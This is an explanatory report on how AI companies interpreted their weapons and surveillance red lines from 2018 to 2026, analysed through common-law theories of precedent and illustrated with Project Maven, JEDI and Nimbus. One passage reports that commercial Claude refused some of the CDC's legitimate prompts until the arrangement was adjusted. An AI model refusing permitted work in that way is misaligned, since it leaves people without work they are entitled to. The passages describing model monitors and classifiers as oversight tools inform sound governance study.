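# How companies have interpreted their AI red lines on weapons and surveillance, 2018 to 2026

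## What a corporate red line says and what it leaves open

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sell it to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies. Since 2018, several of them have publicly ruled out certain uses of it, mostly in weapons and surveillance. A red line is a use that a company has publicly said it will not build for, sell for or permit.

In 2018, after an outcry over Project Maven, an AI contract with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025), Google did not renew the contract and published a list of work it would not pursue (EPIC, *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025). In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, refused to drop two restrictions on military use, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. The U.S. District Court for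 the Northern District of California held that ban unlawful in August (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Companies made many other such choices in the years between. Courts treat their earlier decisions as reasons to decide similar cases the same way, but it is much less clear whether a company's earlier refusals limit what it does later. That depends first on what the company wrote down, and where.

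Companies' red lines cover different acts. Google listed technologies that it would not itself "design or deploy". Microsoft's president wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that "we do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians". Anthropic's rules cover what customers do with Claude. A company can keep a promise about what it designs while a customer builds the prohibited technology on rented servers.

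### Where companies write their red lines

Published principles are the easiest place for a company to add or remove a red line. Google called its 2018 principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". But customers don't sign such principles. Management applies them and can rewrite them, while employees, journalists and campaigners can only object. Google later added a warning that "this list may evolve", and in February 2025 it replaced its principles altogether. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, responded that Google should honor its previous commitments, but it had no power to make the company do so.

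A usage policy is the set of rules customers accept for using a company's AI. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from developing weapons software, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". If the company suspects a violation, it can warn the user or slow, suspend, or close the account. Anthropic also revises the policy on its own. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from a service that tracks such documents, lists five captured versions, the latest dated November 12, 2026. New wording does not necessarily mean a new rule. When Anthropic rewrote its language on law enforcement in 2025, its *Usage Policy Update* stated that the change "does not change what is allowed or prohibited", though outsiders comparing the two texts have only the company's word for that.

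The restrictions on a government customer may differ from those in the public policy. Anthropic reserves the right to agree on different restrictions with some government bodies, fitted to each one's "public mission and legal authorities". This is a government exception, a change to a usage policy that lets chosen government customers do things other customers are not allowed to do. Anthropic decides whether the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate.

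Once a red line is written into a contract, the company can no longer change it alone. Contractors routinely restrict what governments may do with their products, and when a US agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, the seller's usage policy is the default starting point, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). But the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, inserts a clause into commercial contracts that overrides conflicting supplier terms. Under GSA's *Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), a supplier needs the government's agreement to any revision that alters the government's rights. A supplier that believes an agency has broken the agreement may not suspend service on its own unless the contract allows it, and has to pursue its claim "while continuing performance". A company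 may therefore be unable to close a federal agency's account, even if its usage policy says it can.

The Pentagon has bought much of its advanced AI outside these standard terms, through "other transactions". These flexible agreements are exempt from the main federal purchasing rules, and the parties negotiate nearly everything in them, including how to settle disputes. Even a well-drafted prohibition has a weakness, because a supplier's remedies usually come after the use it objects to, as Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract*. Terminating the agreement withdraws the technology but cannot undo an operation that has already taken place.

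Technical safeguards can stop a use before it happens. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Whoever runs the system controls these safeguards. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, built its 2026 Pentagon deal around keeping that control. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims "full discretion over our safety stack" and limits the deployment to the cloud, where OpenAI can update its classifiers.

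Anthropic had far less technical control over its military models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the version of Claude for national security users had a monitor that recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The court described the usage policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit". *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic acknowledged that its constitution, the document that describes the values it trains Claude to hold, does not govern military deployments. Safeguards can also be too restrictive. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement.

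### Open texture and the vehicle in the park

Wherever a company writes its red line, it has to use general words, which leave some cases unclear. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart wrote that a general word has a core of settled meaning and around it "a penumbra of debatable cases". He later called this feature of rules open texture in *The Concept of Law*. Careful drafting can reduce it but not remove it, because people keep inventing things the drafter never considered.

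Hart wrote that for cases in the penumbra, where it is unclear whether a rule applies, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". In a legal system, a judge with no stake in the outcome decides. Under a company's published principles, the company decides, and it has a stake because it either wants the contract or does not. Under a contract that permits any lawful use, the customer decides in practice.

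Hart's critic Lon Fuller doubted that even the core of a rule's meaning was settled. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) retells his counterexample, in which a group of patriots wants to mount a fully working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but Fuller thought nobody could know whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for.

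Fuller's point applies to Anthropic's two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The company told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. Its arguments for the surveillance restriction included the claim that AI makes possible what "existing law was not written to address". A reader who follows the wording would expect both restrictions to stay the same, while one who follows their purpose would expect the weapons restriction to weaken as models become more reliable and the surveillance restriction to last at least until the law is updated.

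### Four sources of vagueness

Some of the doubt comes from undefined terms. A missile is a weapon, but the word alone doesn't establish whether a drone's navigation software or a translation service for an artillery unit counts as one. "Mass surveillance" is even harder to apply, because Smith's announcement did not specify how many people must be watched, for how long or by what method. Microsoft did settle one point in practice, after the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit kept files of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, the company's cloud service. The August 2025 update to Microsoft's *Statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) stated that the company's terms "prohibit this type of usage". On that reading, storing data collected through mass surveillance is enough to cross the line.

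Qualifiers also leave room for interpretation. Google's weapons ban covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or "directly facilitate" injury, and Fortune (2018) immediately complained that it was unclear which weapons this meant. The maker of a program that picks out vehicles in aerial video, for example, can describe its purpose as analysis, and a critic can reply that the analysis exists to guide a strike. The important qualifier in OpenAI's contract is "intentionally", in a clause on domestic surveillance. Tillipman warns that because of this word, the clause might not cover information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of a wider search, in which case the word "may swallow the prohibition". Companies that want to sell maps, radios or email to an army need some qualifier, because a ban on everything that helps to cause injury would cover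 these products too.

Some red lines rely on standards that the company doesn't set. Google ruled out surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms" without naming the norms, and OpenAI's contract permits all lawful purposes "consistent with applicable law". Law has definitions, courts and some democratic authority, which a company's own ethics lack. But a red line based on law changes whenever the law changes or officials interpret it differently, even if the company's wording stays the same. OpenAI maintains that its contract fixes the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". Washington Technology found only limited support for this in the published excerpt, which gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but omits the language that would show whether later versions apply.

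The easiest gap to miss is indirect use, where customers rent ordinary computing services and build their own military tools. Google's list of forbidden applications did not mention such customers. The same document mentioned "general-purpose tools" elsewhere, as one factor to weigh when judging Google's involvement. Anthropic closed part of this gap by extending its policy to "customers accessing Claude through cloud providers and authorized resellers", but this does not let Anthropic see what those customers do.

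### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish two ways of drafting a prohibition, as a rule or as a standard. A rule specifies what is prohibited before anyone acts, while a standard leaves that to whoever later judges the act. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules generally take more work to write but less to interpret and apply. Anthropic's ban on fire-control software is close to a rule, because an engineer can check whether it applies before writing any code. Google's promise to proceed with risky technology only where "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks" is a standard.

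Detailed rules tend to prohibit too much. Anthropic's public policy bars "battlefield management", facial recognition and predictive policing, so the company can hardly serve a defence ministry without a government exception. Broad standards avoid that problem, but companies apply them in private, without the published judgments that let litigants see how a court has applied a standard. Outsiders have only the original wording and whatever they can infer from the contracts a company took or refused.

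### Buying through an intermediary

A government agency can use a model without signing an agreement with its developer. It may get the model through a cloud company that hosts it, or hire a prime contractor (the company that holds the main contract) to build the model into a larger system. Claude, for example, reached classified networks inside the Maven Smart System, a product of the data-analysis company Palantir. In that arrangement, the agency has a contract with Palantir, and Palantir has a separate commercial agreement with Anthropic. Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, so the developer's agreement with the government may not determine how soldiers use the model.

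The developer may also see very little of how its model is used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's role in deploying models on Pentagon systems ended once it provided the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. Anthropic could not view the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Updating the model meant replacing it completely, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new version before use. Asking the intermediary was one way to learn more, but it carried risks. An Anthropic executive made a comment to a Pentagon software vendor about the use of Claude in one operation. An under secretary later cited the "questioning" among his reasons for treating the company as a security risk, although Anthropic's chief executive had by then confirmed that the company had no objection.

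Customers are paying partly for a supplier's limited view of what they do. No army wants its suppliers reading its plans, and Smith presented Microsoft's refusal to open customers' files as a principle equal to its ban on mass surveillance. As a result, the company may depend on others to discover a breach. In May 2025, Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, and reported no evidence of violations by the Israeli defence ministry. Four months later, prompted by The Guardian's reporting, it found evidence in its own business records that supported the newspaper's account.

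### The forms a refusal takes

A refusal decision is a company's specific choice not to bid, sell, renew, keep serving a customer or accept a contract term because of a red line. A company that declines to bid gives up possible revenue but breaks no promise to a customer, and the public may never hear of the decision. A company that declines to renew, as Google did with Project Maven, finishes the existing work first. A company that suspends sales stops selling a product to a whole class of customers, such as police forces, for a fixed period or until some condition changes.

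A company can cut off a customer selectively. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled specified cloud and AI subscriptions of the Israeli defence ministry but continued its cybersecurity work in the country. A company can also keep a customer and withhold a product. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, but not with "guardrails off" models or on edge devices, which are hardware in the field that can run a model without the cloud.

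A company can draw a red line by rejecting a contract term, which is what led to Anthropic's exclusion. The Pentagon wanted an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let it use the AI for anything the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the negotiations and kept two.

Some of these choices reveal more than others about the red line behind them. Anthropic gave its reasons in public and in emails that a court later quoted. Microsoft explained much less. It disclosed that after the attacks of October 7, 2023, the Israeli government had sent it emergency requests for help rescuing hostages, and that it had approved some and denied others. Its statement did not describe the requests it denied or explain how they differed from the ones it approved.

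## How an earlier decision binds a later one in common law

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, courts rather than legislatures built much of the law of contracts, trusts and civil wrongs, one dispute at a time, using earlier decisions as precedents for similar later cases. Unlike Microsoft, a judge who decides a similar case differently has to explain why.

People also reason from precedent outside courts. Lawson's *Constitutional Case Against Precedent* (1994) describes "Precedent", a 1987 article by the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer, as a study of "a general social phenomenon". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the legal philosopher Grant Lamond observes that many institutions treat their past decisions as limits on what they may do now, even if they no longer agree with those decisions. Individuals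 seldom do this, and instead use their last decision as a shortcut, which they reconsider if they have doubts. A company could treat its earlier decisions in either way.

### Binding and persuasive authority

Schauer's *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) distinguishes two kinds of precedent. Vertical precedent requires a lower court to follow the decisions of the courts above it. Horizontal precedent, or *stare decisis*, requires a court to follow its own earlier decisions, even if it has new judges or its judges now disagree with those decisions. No AI company has authority over another, so a company's earlier refusals could bind it only as horizontal precedent.

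A binding precedent makes a difference when a later judge disagrees with it. She must follow it, Schauer writes in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, "even if the current decision-maker disagrees with that decision". This is different from learning from experience. In Schauer's example, a cook boils an egg for six minutes, likes the result and boils the next egg for six minutes too. The cook does this because six minutes is the right time, and has no obligation to repeat it. Judges can learn from earlier decisions in the same way. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to enforce a car buyer's signed waiver of the normal warranties, because the dealer had so much more bargaining power. A judge in another state who finds that opinion convincing may decide her own case the same way, but she is free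 to ignore it.

This makes it hard to tell whether a company is following precedent. If it turns down two similar contracts, it may have judged each one on its merits. Better evidence would be a contract that its managers wanted and considered harmless, but declined because they had refused a similar one before.

Courts call the decisions they may disregard "persuasive", as Hardisty notes in *Reflections On Stare Decisis*. *Precedent and the Rule of Law* says courts have a reason to follow these decisions but no obligation to, and argues that they should explain themselves whenever they depart from a relevant precedent.

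One AI company's refusal can only be persuasive for another, as a New Jersey court's decision is in another state. How persuasive it is depends on how much reason there is to think it correct, given who decided, on what evidence and with how much time. Lamond calls this theoretical authority. Anthropic's two arguments against the Pentagon's terms differ in how persuasive they are for other companies. Its claim that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare drew on knowledge of its own model, and a competitor with a better-tested system could fairly answer that the claim did not apply. Its claim that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind applies to every supplier. A competitor might also copy a refusal because it fears bad press, even if it finds the reasons unconvincing.

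### Following, distinguishing and overruling

A judgment typically sets out the facts, the disputed question of law, the court's reasoning, its ruling and the result. The ruling, or *ratio decidendi*, is the part that binds later courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a trustee who wrongly gives away property that he holds for someone else. The recipient acted in good faith but paid nothing for the property, and the court rules that she must return it.

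Suppose a later recipient also paid nothing, but has since used the property as security for a loan. The court can follow the earlier ruling and order her to return it. Or it can distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. It would then rule that a recipient who paid nothing may keep the property if she has relied on having it and would lose out by returning it. The new ruling must keep all the conditions in the old one while adding to them, and it must still produce the old result on the old facts. Even a lower court may distinguish the highest court's decisions in this way.

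Only some courts can overrule an earlier decision, which means openly rejecting it as wrong. A court that can overrule itself usually needs to find the old decision "clearly" or "plainly" wrong. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held until 1966 that it could not overrule itself, according to Lamond's *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* (2006).

Lamond finds predictability a better argument than fairness for following a decision that one believes to be wrong. People can plan around decisions they can foresee, but one litigant's undeserved luck is no reason to repeat the mistake for the next. Schauer argues in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that precedent can require a court, for the sake of stability, to give the same answer in cases that really differ, which he accepts is a drawback.

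Before following or distinguishing a case, a court has to establish what the case stands for. In Donoghue v Stevenson (1932), the House of Lords held that a manufacturer could be liable to a woman who said she fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it. The ruling might cover only drinks, everything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. Judges choose between such readings by looking at the original court's reasoning. Google's decision not to renew its Project Maven contract raises the same problem. It could be read as a refusal to analyse drone footage, to help armies find targets, or to do any military AI work, and each reading leaves Google free to accept different contracts.

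### Rules or reasons

Courts distinguish a case from a precedent when the principle behind the precedent does not apply, and also when it does apply but something new outweighs it. Many lawyers think of a precedent as a rule that the court lays down for later cases, but it would be odd to let every lower court add exceptions to a rule. Some theorists reply that the principle behind the ruling binds instead, but this explains only why courts distinguish cases to which the principle does not apply.

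Lamond's *Do Precedents Create Rules?* (2005) argues that they do not. The earlier court weighed the reasons on each side of one dispute, and later courts must assume that it weighed them correctly. They can distinguish the case by pointing to something new, but not by relying on a fact that the earlier court had before it, because that would imply that the court got the balance wrong. On this view, a company that refused a request knowing that the customer was an ally could not justify accepting a matching request a year later by saying that the new customer is also an ally.

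Lamond argues that a judge who dislikes a precedent can avoid it only by pointing to a difference that itself strengthens the argument against the earlier result. A court cannot escape a ruling about jewellery just because the new case is about land, unless land raises some special consideration. The legal theorist Larry Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons. McBride (2018), in *No Reasons*, objects that Lamond misdescribes the main rival account, by the philosopher Joseph Raz, which treats precedents as rules that later courts may narrow within limits.

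### The reason model

The philosopher John Horty has developed Lamond's idea into a formal model. His *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) proves that this model is equivalent to an apparently different model of precedent, in which courts modify earlier rules within the two limits described above. It therefore matters little whether rules or reasons are used to work out what a later court may do.

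The model describes a case by its factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) represents a decided case as a triple (s, X, x), where s is the set of factors present, X is the reason for the decision, and x is the outcome. The reason is a set of factors in s that favour the outcome and that the judge considers sufficient for it. The judge's decision ranks X, and any larger set of factors for the winning side that includes X, above every set of opposing factors in s.

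A collection of decisions is inconsistent if it ranks one set of factors both above and below another. The model's only constraint is that a later judge who starts with a consistent collection must not make it inconsistent.

To see how this would work in a company, imagine an AI developer that receives requests from several armies, with the following factors:

- r1: the output helps to choose targets (favours refusing)
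- a1: a human makes the final choice (favours accepting)
- a2: the customer is an ally (favours accepting)
- a3: the developer has tested the system to a published standard (favours accepting)

An allied army asks for a system that has not been through such testing, and a human will make the final choice. The developer refuses and gives r1 as its reason. The case is ({r1, a1, a2}, {r1}, refuse). It establishes that {a1, a2} < {r1}, where "<" means "ranks below", so {a1} < {r1} and {a2} < {r1}.

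An army that is not an ally then asks for the same system, so the factors are r1 and a1. The only factor in favour is a1, so accepting would mean ranking it above r1, or {r1} < {a1}. The developer has already ranked them the other way, so it must refuse.

Another non-allied army asks for a system that the developer has tested to the published standard. The developer may refuse again, or it may accept by relying on a1 and a3 together, which gives {r1} < {a1, a3}. Accepting does not contradict the original refusal, because the developer did not weigh a3 in that case.

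If the developer accepts, that decision also binds it. Suppose the allied army returns and asks for the tested system. The only factor against is r1, so a refusal would rank r1 above {a1, a2, a3} and therefore above {a1, a3}. The earlier acceptance ranked {a1, a3} above r1, so the developer must say yes. It could refuse if it had a new objection, such as evidence that the army's reviewers approve every target without looking.

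| Request | Factors | What the earlier decisions require | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, untested system | r1, a1, a2 | Nothing | Refuse, because of r1 |
| Non-ally, untested system | r1, a1 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Non-ally, tested system | r1, a1, a3 | Nothing | Accept, because of a1 and a3 |
| Ally, tested system | r1, a1, a2, a3 | Accept | Accept |

The contracts a company accepts may matter at least as much as those it refuses, though discussions of red lines usually focus on refusals. *Precedent as Permission* argues that precedents identify options open to a court as well as ruling others out. Likewise, someone at a company who wants it to take a contract can point to a similar one it has already signed.

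The reason a company gives for a decision also affects how that decision binds it later. If the developer had accepted the tested system only because it had been tested (a3), it would have ranked testing by itself above r1. It would then have to accept a tested system in which no human makes the final choice, unless it treated the lack of a human decision as a separate objection.

A company that gives no reason for a decision keeps more freedom in later ones, because outsiders can infer much less from it. They must use what Horty called the result model, which treats all the factors on the winning side as the reason. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that a precedent then settles a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for that side. If the allied army had also had a record of killing civilians, an unexplained refusal would show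 only that this record and r1 together outweighed a1 and a2. The developer could still accept a request from an army with a clean record.

A court judgment has some force even without stated reasons. Capps (2026), in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, argues that later judges must revise their beliefs on the assumption that the judgment was correct, even when the original judges produced no controlling opinion. Judges need to know the facts of the earlier case to do this, but Microsoft withheld both the facts and the reasons behind its decision.

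The model has weaknesses as a guide to companies. Someone has to list the factors and decide which side each one favours before using it. It also lets any new factor in favour of accepting, however trivial, reopen the question, and a company that wants a contract will look hard for one. Lamond's demand that the difference provide a real justification is stricter, but someone has to judge the justification.

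Two of a company's past decisions may also require opposite answers to the same request. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) deals with some conflicts between courts by discarding decisions that ignored a binding precedent from a higher court. A company has no higher court to help it choose which of its own decisions to discard.

### What a company would need for binding precedent

Precedents bind in court because judges record the facts and state their reasons, the decision-maker is separate from the parties, someone is entitled to invoke the precedent, and courts overrule openly. A company could keep records, give reasons and announce reversals on its own. It would have to give power to other people to have an independent decision-maker or someone entitled to hold it to its past decisions.

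A company could record the facts of each refusal internally without much trouble, but publishing them would be harder because customers want their plans kept secret and some of those plans are classified. It could publish summaries that don't name customers, but these might leave out the details needed to tell one case from another.

The reasons given for a decision need to be specific enough for later decision-makers to use. In *Dillon v. Legg* (California, 1968), a dissenting judge complained that the majority had given later courts too little guidance. Stevens (2020), in *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?*, connects this complaint to the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's claim that courts always have a duty to formulate a general norm. Companies can also formulate general norms when they make decisions, and Google has compared its internal reviews to case law. But a company's stated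 reasons may not be its real ones. Barzun, in *Impeaching Precedent*, asks whether a decision should lose weight as precedent if historical evidence shows that the court gave in to political pressure or had improper motives. Similarly, when a company refuses a contract after a staff protest, later managers can dismiss the refusal as a concession that set no precedent.

A company could let an outside panel decide what its earlier refusals cover, so that no party to a dispute also decides it. The panel would be independent only as long as the company could not dismiss its members or ignore their rulings.

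In court, a party can cite a helpful precedent and appeal if the judge ignores it. When a company changes how it interprets a red line, the people with the most to lose, such as those a customer puts under surveillance, are not parties to the contract and may never learn of the change. A company could give employees or outside groups a formal right to object on their behalf and to receive written reasons.

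A company needs only a public statement to overrule an earlier decision openly, as Google did when it replaced its principles in 2025. But it can also accept the kind of work it once refused without mentioning the refusal. Courts can use precedent selectively too. Baude's *Precedent and Discretion* (2020) warns that letting US Supreme Court justices choose when to follow precedent turns it "from a tool to constrain discretion into a tool to expand discretion". A company would do the same if it cited an old refusal to turn away customers it disliked, then ignored that refusal when it got a better offer.

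### Habit and reputation

Skeptics can argue that what looks like precedent in a company is only habit, or concern for its reputation. Lamond gives the example of a firm that orders stationery from a supplier in January. The firm may raise hopes of another order later in the year, but it "does not create a precedent for itself". A past decision does not by itself entitle anyone to expect the same again, and even an institution that has always followed its past decisions can announce that it will stop. On the skeptics' view, a company keeps to an earlier refusal while it still agrees with it, or while the harm from breaking it would outweigh the value of the new contract.

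It is also doubtful how far a supreme court is bound by its own decisions. No higher court punishes it for ignoring them, so it depends on professional habit and on what lawyers and the public will think. Edmundson (2007), in *Schauer on Precedent in the U.S. Supreme Court*, disputes Schauer's view that precedent binds that court only weakly. If a court's settled practice can constrain it without an outside enforcer, a company's might too. Lamond also allows that when an institution has a practice of following its past decisions, people who rely on that practice can legitimately expect it to continue. Unlike the buyer of stationery, a company that publishes a red line and uses it to recruit engineers has invited such reliance.

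Habit can constrain a company because anyone who proposes an exception has to justify it. Reputation can hold managers to a refusal they now regard as a mistake, just as a binding precedent can hold a judge to a decision the judge thinks is wrong. But reputation can also push a company to abandon a refusal once the public or the government turns against that refusal, and it has little effect when the new contract is classified. A judge has to follow a binding precedent even when the public or the government opposes it, or when the case is closed to the public.

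## Google's weapons ban and its first contracts, 2018 to 2022

Google decided to leave Project Maven a few days before it published its first red lines, the AI Principles. Its later contracts can be compared with either that decision or the principles, but the two differ in scope.

### Project Maven

In September 2017, Google signed a contract under Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to interpret drone video. Google's software picked out objects in the footage. Diane Greene, who then ran Google Cloud, described the work on Google's blog as "low-res object identification" and wrote that "saving lives was the overarching intent".

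In an open letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, printed by IT-Online (2018), employees who objected to Maven called it "a customised AI surveillance engine" for Wide Area Motion Imagery, aerial video that covers a large area at once. They wanted Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures and noted that the technology could improve the targeting of drone strikes. The count later passed 4,000, and a dozen employees resigned, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google introduces 'Artificial Intelligence principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* (2018). Google replied that most of the employees had signed before it had a chance to explain the work, which it called "non-offensive", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's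 *'The business of war'*.

On June 1, 2018, an executive reportedly told staff that Google would not seek to extend its work on Maven, according to the Arms Control Association. Six days later, Greene publicly confirmed that there would be no follow-on work, but she rejected the demand to cancel the existing contract, writing that "Google Cloud honors its contracts". The contract was due to expire in 2019. The Next Web reports that it was worth a few million dollars and that Palantir took over the work.

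The employees had asked for a rule against all warfare technology, and Google did not adopt one. Greene's post did not explain exactly what was wrong with Maven. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, offered an explanation at a conference in November 2019. Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019) reports him saying that the decision was about "a discrete contract, not a broader statement" on working with the Pentagon, and that Google had pressed "the reset button" while it developed principles and review processes. On this account, the refusal was a pause and had little bearing on other contracts once the principles existed.

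### The four exclusions

Google published the principles on June 7, 2018. They set out seven objectives for AI, such as avoiding unfair bias, and then four kinds of application that Google would not design or deploy:

- "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm". Where there was a "material risk of harm", Google would go ahead "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and with safety constraints.
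- Weapons, and other technologies with a "principal purpose or implementation" that "is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
- Any technology that would "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".
- Any technology "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

In the harm clause, the word "overall" allows a technology that injures some people if it helps enough others. The words "we believe" make Google's own estimate the test, so proof that the risks outweighed the benefits would not show that Google had broken its promise.

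In the weapons clause, the qualifiers most naturally apply to "other technologies", which leaves weapons banned outright. "Implementation" widens the ban, so a program written to count cars would fall under it if Google deployed the program chiefly to select people for attack. "Principal" exempts anything whose main use is peaceful. "Directly" excludes remote contributions to an injury, but the clause does not specify how remote they must be. Because the clause concerns injury to people, software that helps destroy an empty radar station is outside it, unless the software counts as part of a weapon.

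The surveillance clause covers using information as well as gathering it, so it can apply to a company that analyses footage an army has filmed. The clause is weak because it depends on accepted norms. Peter Asaro, an academic who had organised a letter against Maven, complained in Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* that the norms on espionage, mass surveillance and drone surveillance are all "contested and debated". It is hard to show that a practice violates an accepted norm when governments disagree about it, so the clause is weakest for the most disputed kinds of surveillance.

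The human rights clause refers only to a technology's purpose. Taken literally, it would not cover a face-detection service built for general use, even if a government used it to persecute people. The weapons clause does not have this gap because it also refers to implementation.

After the list, Google added that it was "not developing AI for use in weapons" but would continue working with "governments and the military in many other areas". Its examples were cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. A Pentagon contract was therefore not in itself a breach. But the examples are all far from combat, and they do not include intelligence analysis, which was Maven's field.

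In a post the same day, Greene worded the ban differently again, writing that Google Cloud would not "support the use of AI for weaponized systems". Supporting a weapons system, unlike designing or deploying one, could include hosting its data. Greene, whose division sold cloud computing to governments, had thus given the broadest version of the ban, but people went on to quote the formal list.

### Would Maven have broken the principles?

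Maven's software labeled video, and an analyst could use the labels to find a stranded soldier, watch a road or locate someone the military intended to kill. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said at the 2019 conference, "It was not a weapons project". He has a good case if the weapons clause depends on what the software was made for. If it depends on implementation, the answer depends on how often the labels led to strikes and how much analysts and commanders decided between the label and the strike. The public descriptions of the contract don't include that information.

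Maven fits the surveillance clause more easily, since it plainly used information for surveillance. It is unclear whether this kind of drone surveillance violated an internationally accepted norm, and Asaro's objection applies to that question.

Google's principles also listed factors for judging a technology with several uses. One was how closely the technology was related, or adaptable, to a harmful use. Another was whether Google was supplying general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or building something custom. Both factors would count against Maven if the employees were right that it was a customised system. But Google had promised only to weigh these factors, so they did not oblige it to refuse such a project.

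On the wording of the principles alone, Maven was a borderline case that Google could have defended. But a Google representative said in June 2018 that if the principles had come out earlier, the company would probably not have joined the project, because even non-offensive work of this kind came too close. A manager who later asked only whether a contract fell within the four exclusions would therefore be applying an easier test than the one Google said it would have applied to Maven.

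### The JEDI competition

The first large test came four months later. The Pentagon wanted to award one company the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract for cloud computing, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The winner would store much of the department's data and run software on it. Unlike Maven, JEDI was not a contract for a particular AI product.

Google declined to bid on JEDI, the Pentagon's $10bn cloud contract, in October 2018 and gave two reasons. "We couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles", a spokesman said in ITPro's *Google drops out of $10bn Pentagon cloud project*. Google also lacked government certifications that parts of the contract required. Aileen Black, who led Google's US government business, told Federal News Network (2018) that JEDI required Level 6 certification, the Pentagon's security standard for clouds that hold secret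 data, and that only Amazon appeared to have it. She also objected to the choice of a single supplier, and said Google could have offered "a very compelling solution for portions of it" if the Pentagon had allowed several.

The number of suppliers matters to the principles as well as to Google's business. A company that runs the only cloud has to host whatever the department puts on it, including work on weapons, while one of several suppliers can bid for the payroll and leave the targeting software to a competitor. On this reading, Google refused because it could not know or choose what it would be hosting. That extended the principles well beyond Maven, where Google knew what the software was for, to ordinary computing services.

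Black said the decision was unrelated to Maven, so Google did not present it as an extension of its earlier refusal. Google did follow its new AI principles, at least partly. It is hard to tell how much they mattered, because a company that cannot qualify for a contract gives up little by also objecting to it on principle. Alfred Rivera, a former Pentagon technology official, suggested further business reasons, saying Google had been reluctant to build separate infrastructure for one customer or to give the Pentagon direct access to its systems.

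Having two reasons also weakened JEDI as a precedent, because Google's statement doesn't show whether the doubt about its principles was enough by itself. If it was, Horty's model implies that Google should have refused any later contract that raised the same doubt and had no more in its favour. If Google needed both reasons, its JEDI decision set no precedent for contracts for which it had the right certifications.

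In his November 2019 speech, Walker said Google was seeking further certifications so that it could provide cloud services for classified data. Google was already working with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center on cybersecurity, healthcare and business automation. Walker still ruled out weapons, calling them "not an area that we're pursuing, given our background".

### Project Nimbus

In May 2021, Google announced that it and Amazon would supply cloud computing to the Israeli government under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. The customers included the Ministry of Defense and the Israeli Security Agency (Shin Bet). Google said it was "delighted to have been chosen to help digitally transform" the country.

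Google's staff had been more worried in private. In December 2020, a company lawyer, Edward du Boulay, told executives in an email that if Google won the bid, it would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Israel could change the terms by itself, and Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages if Israel broke the rules on permitted uses. The email appears in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024).

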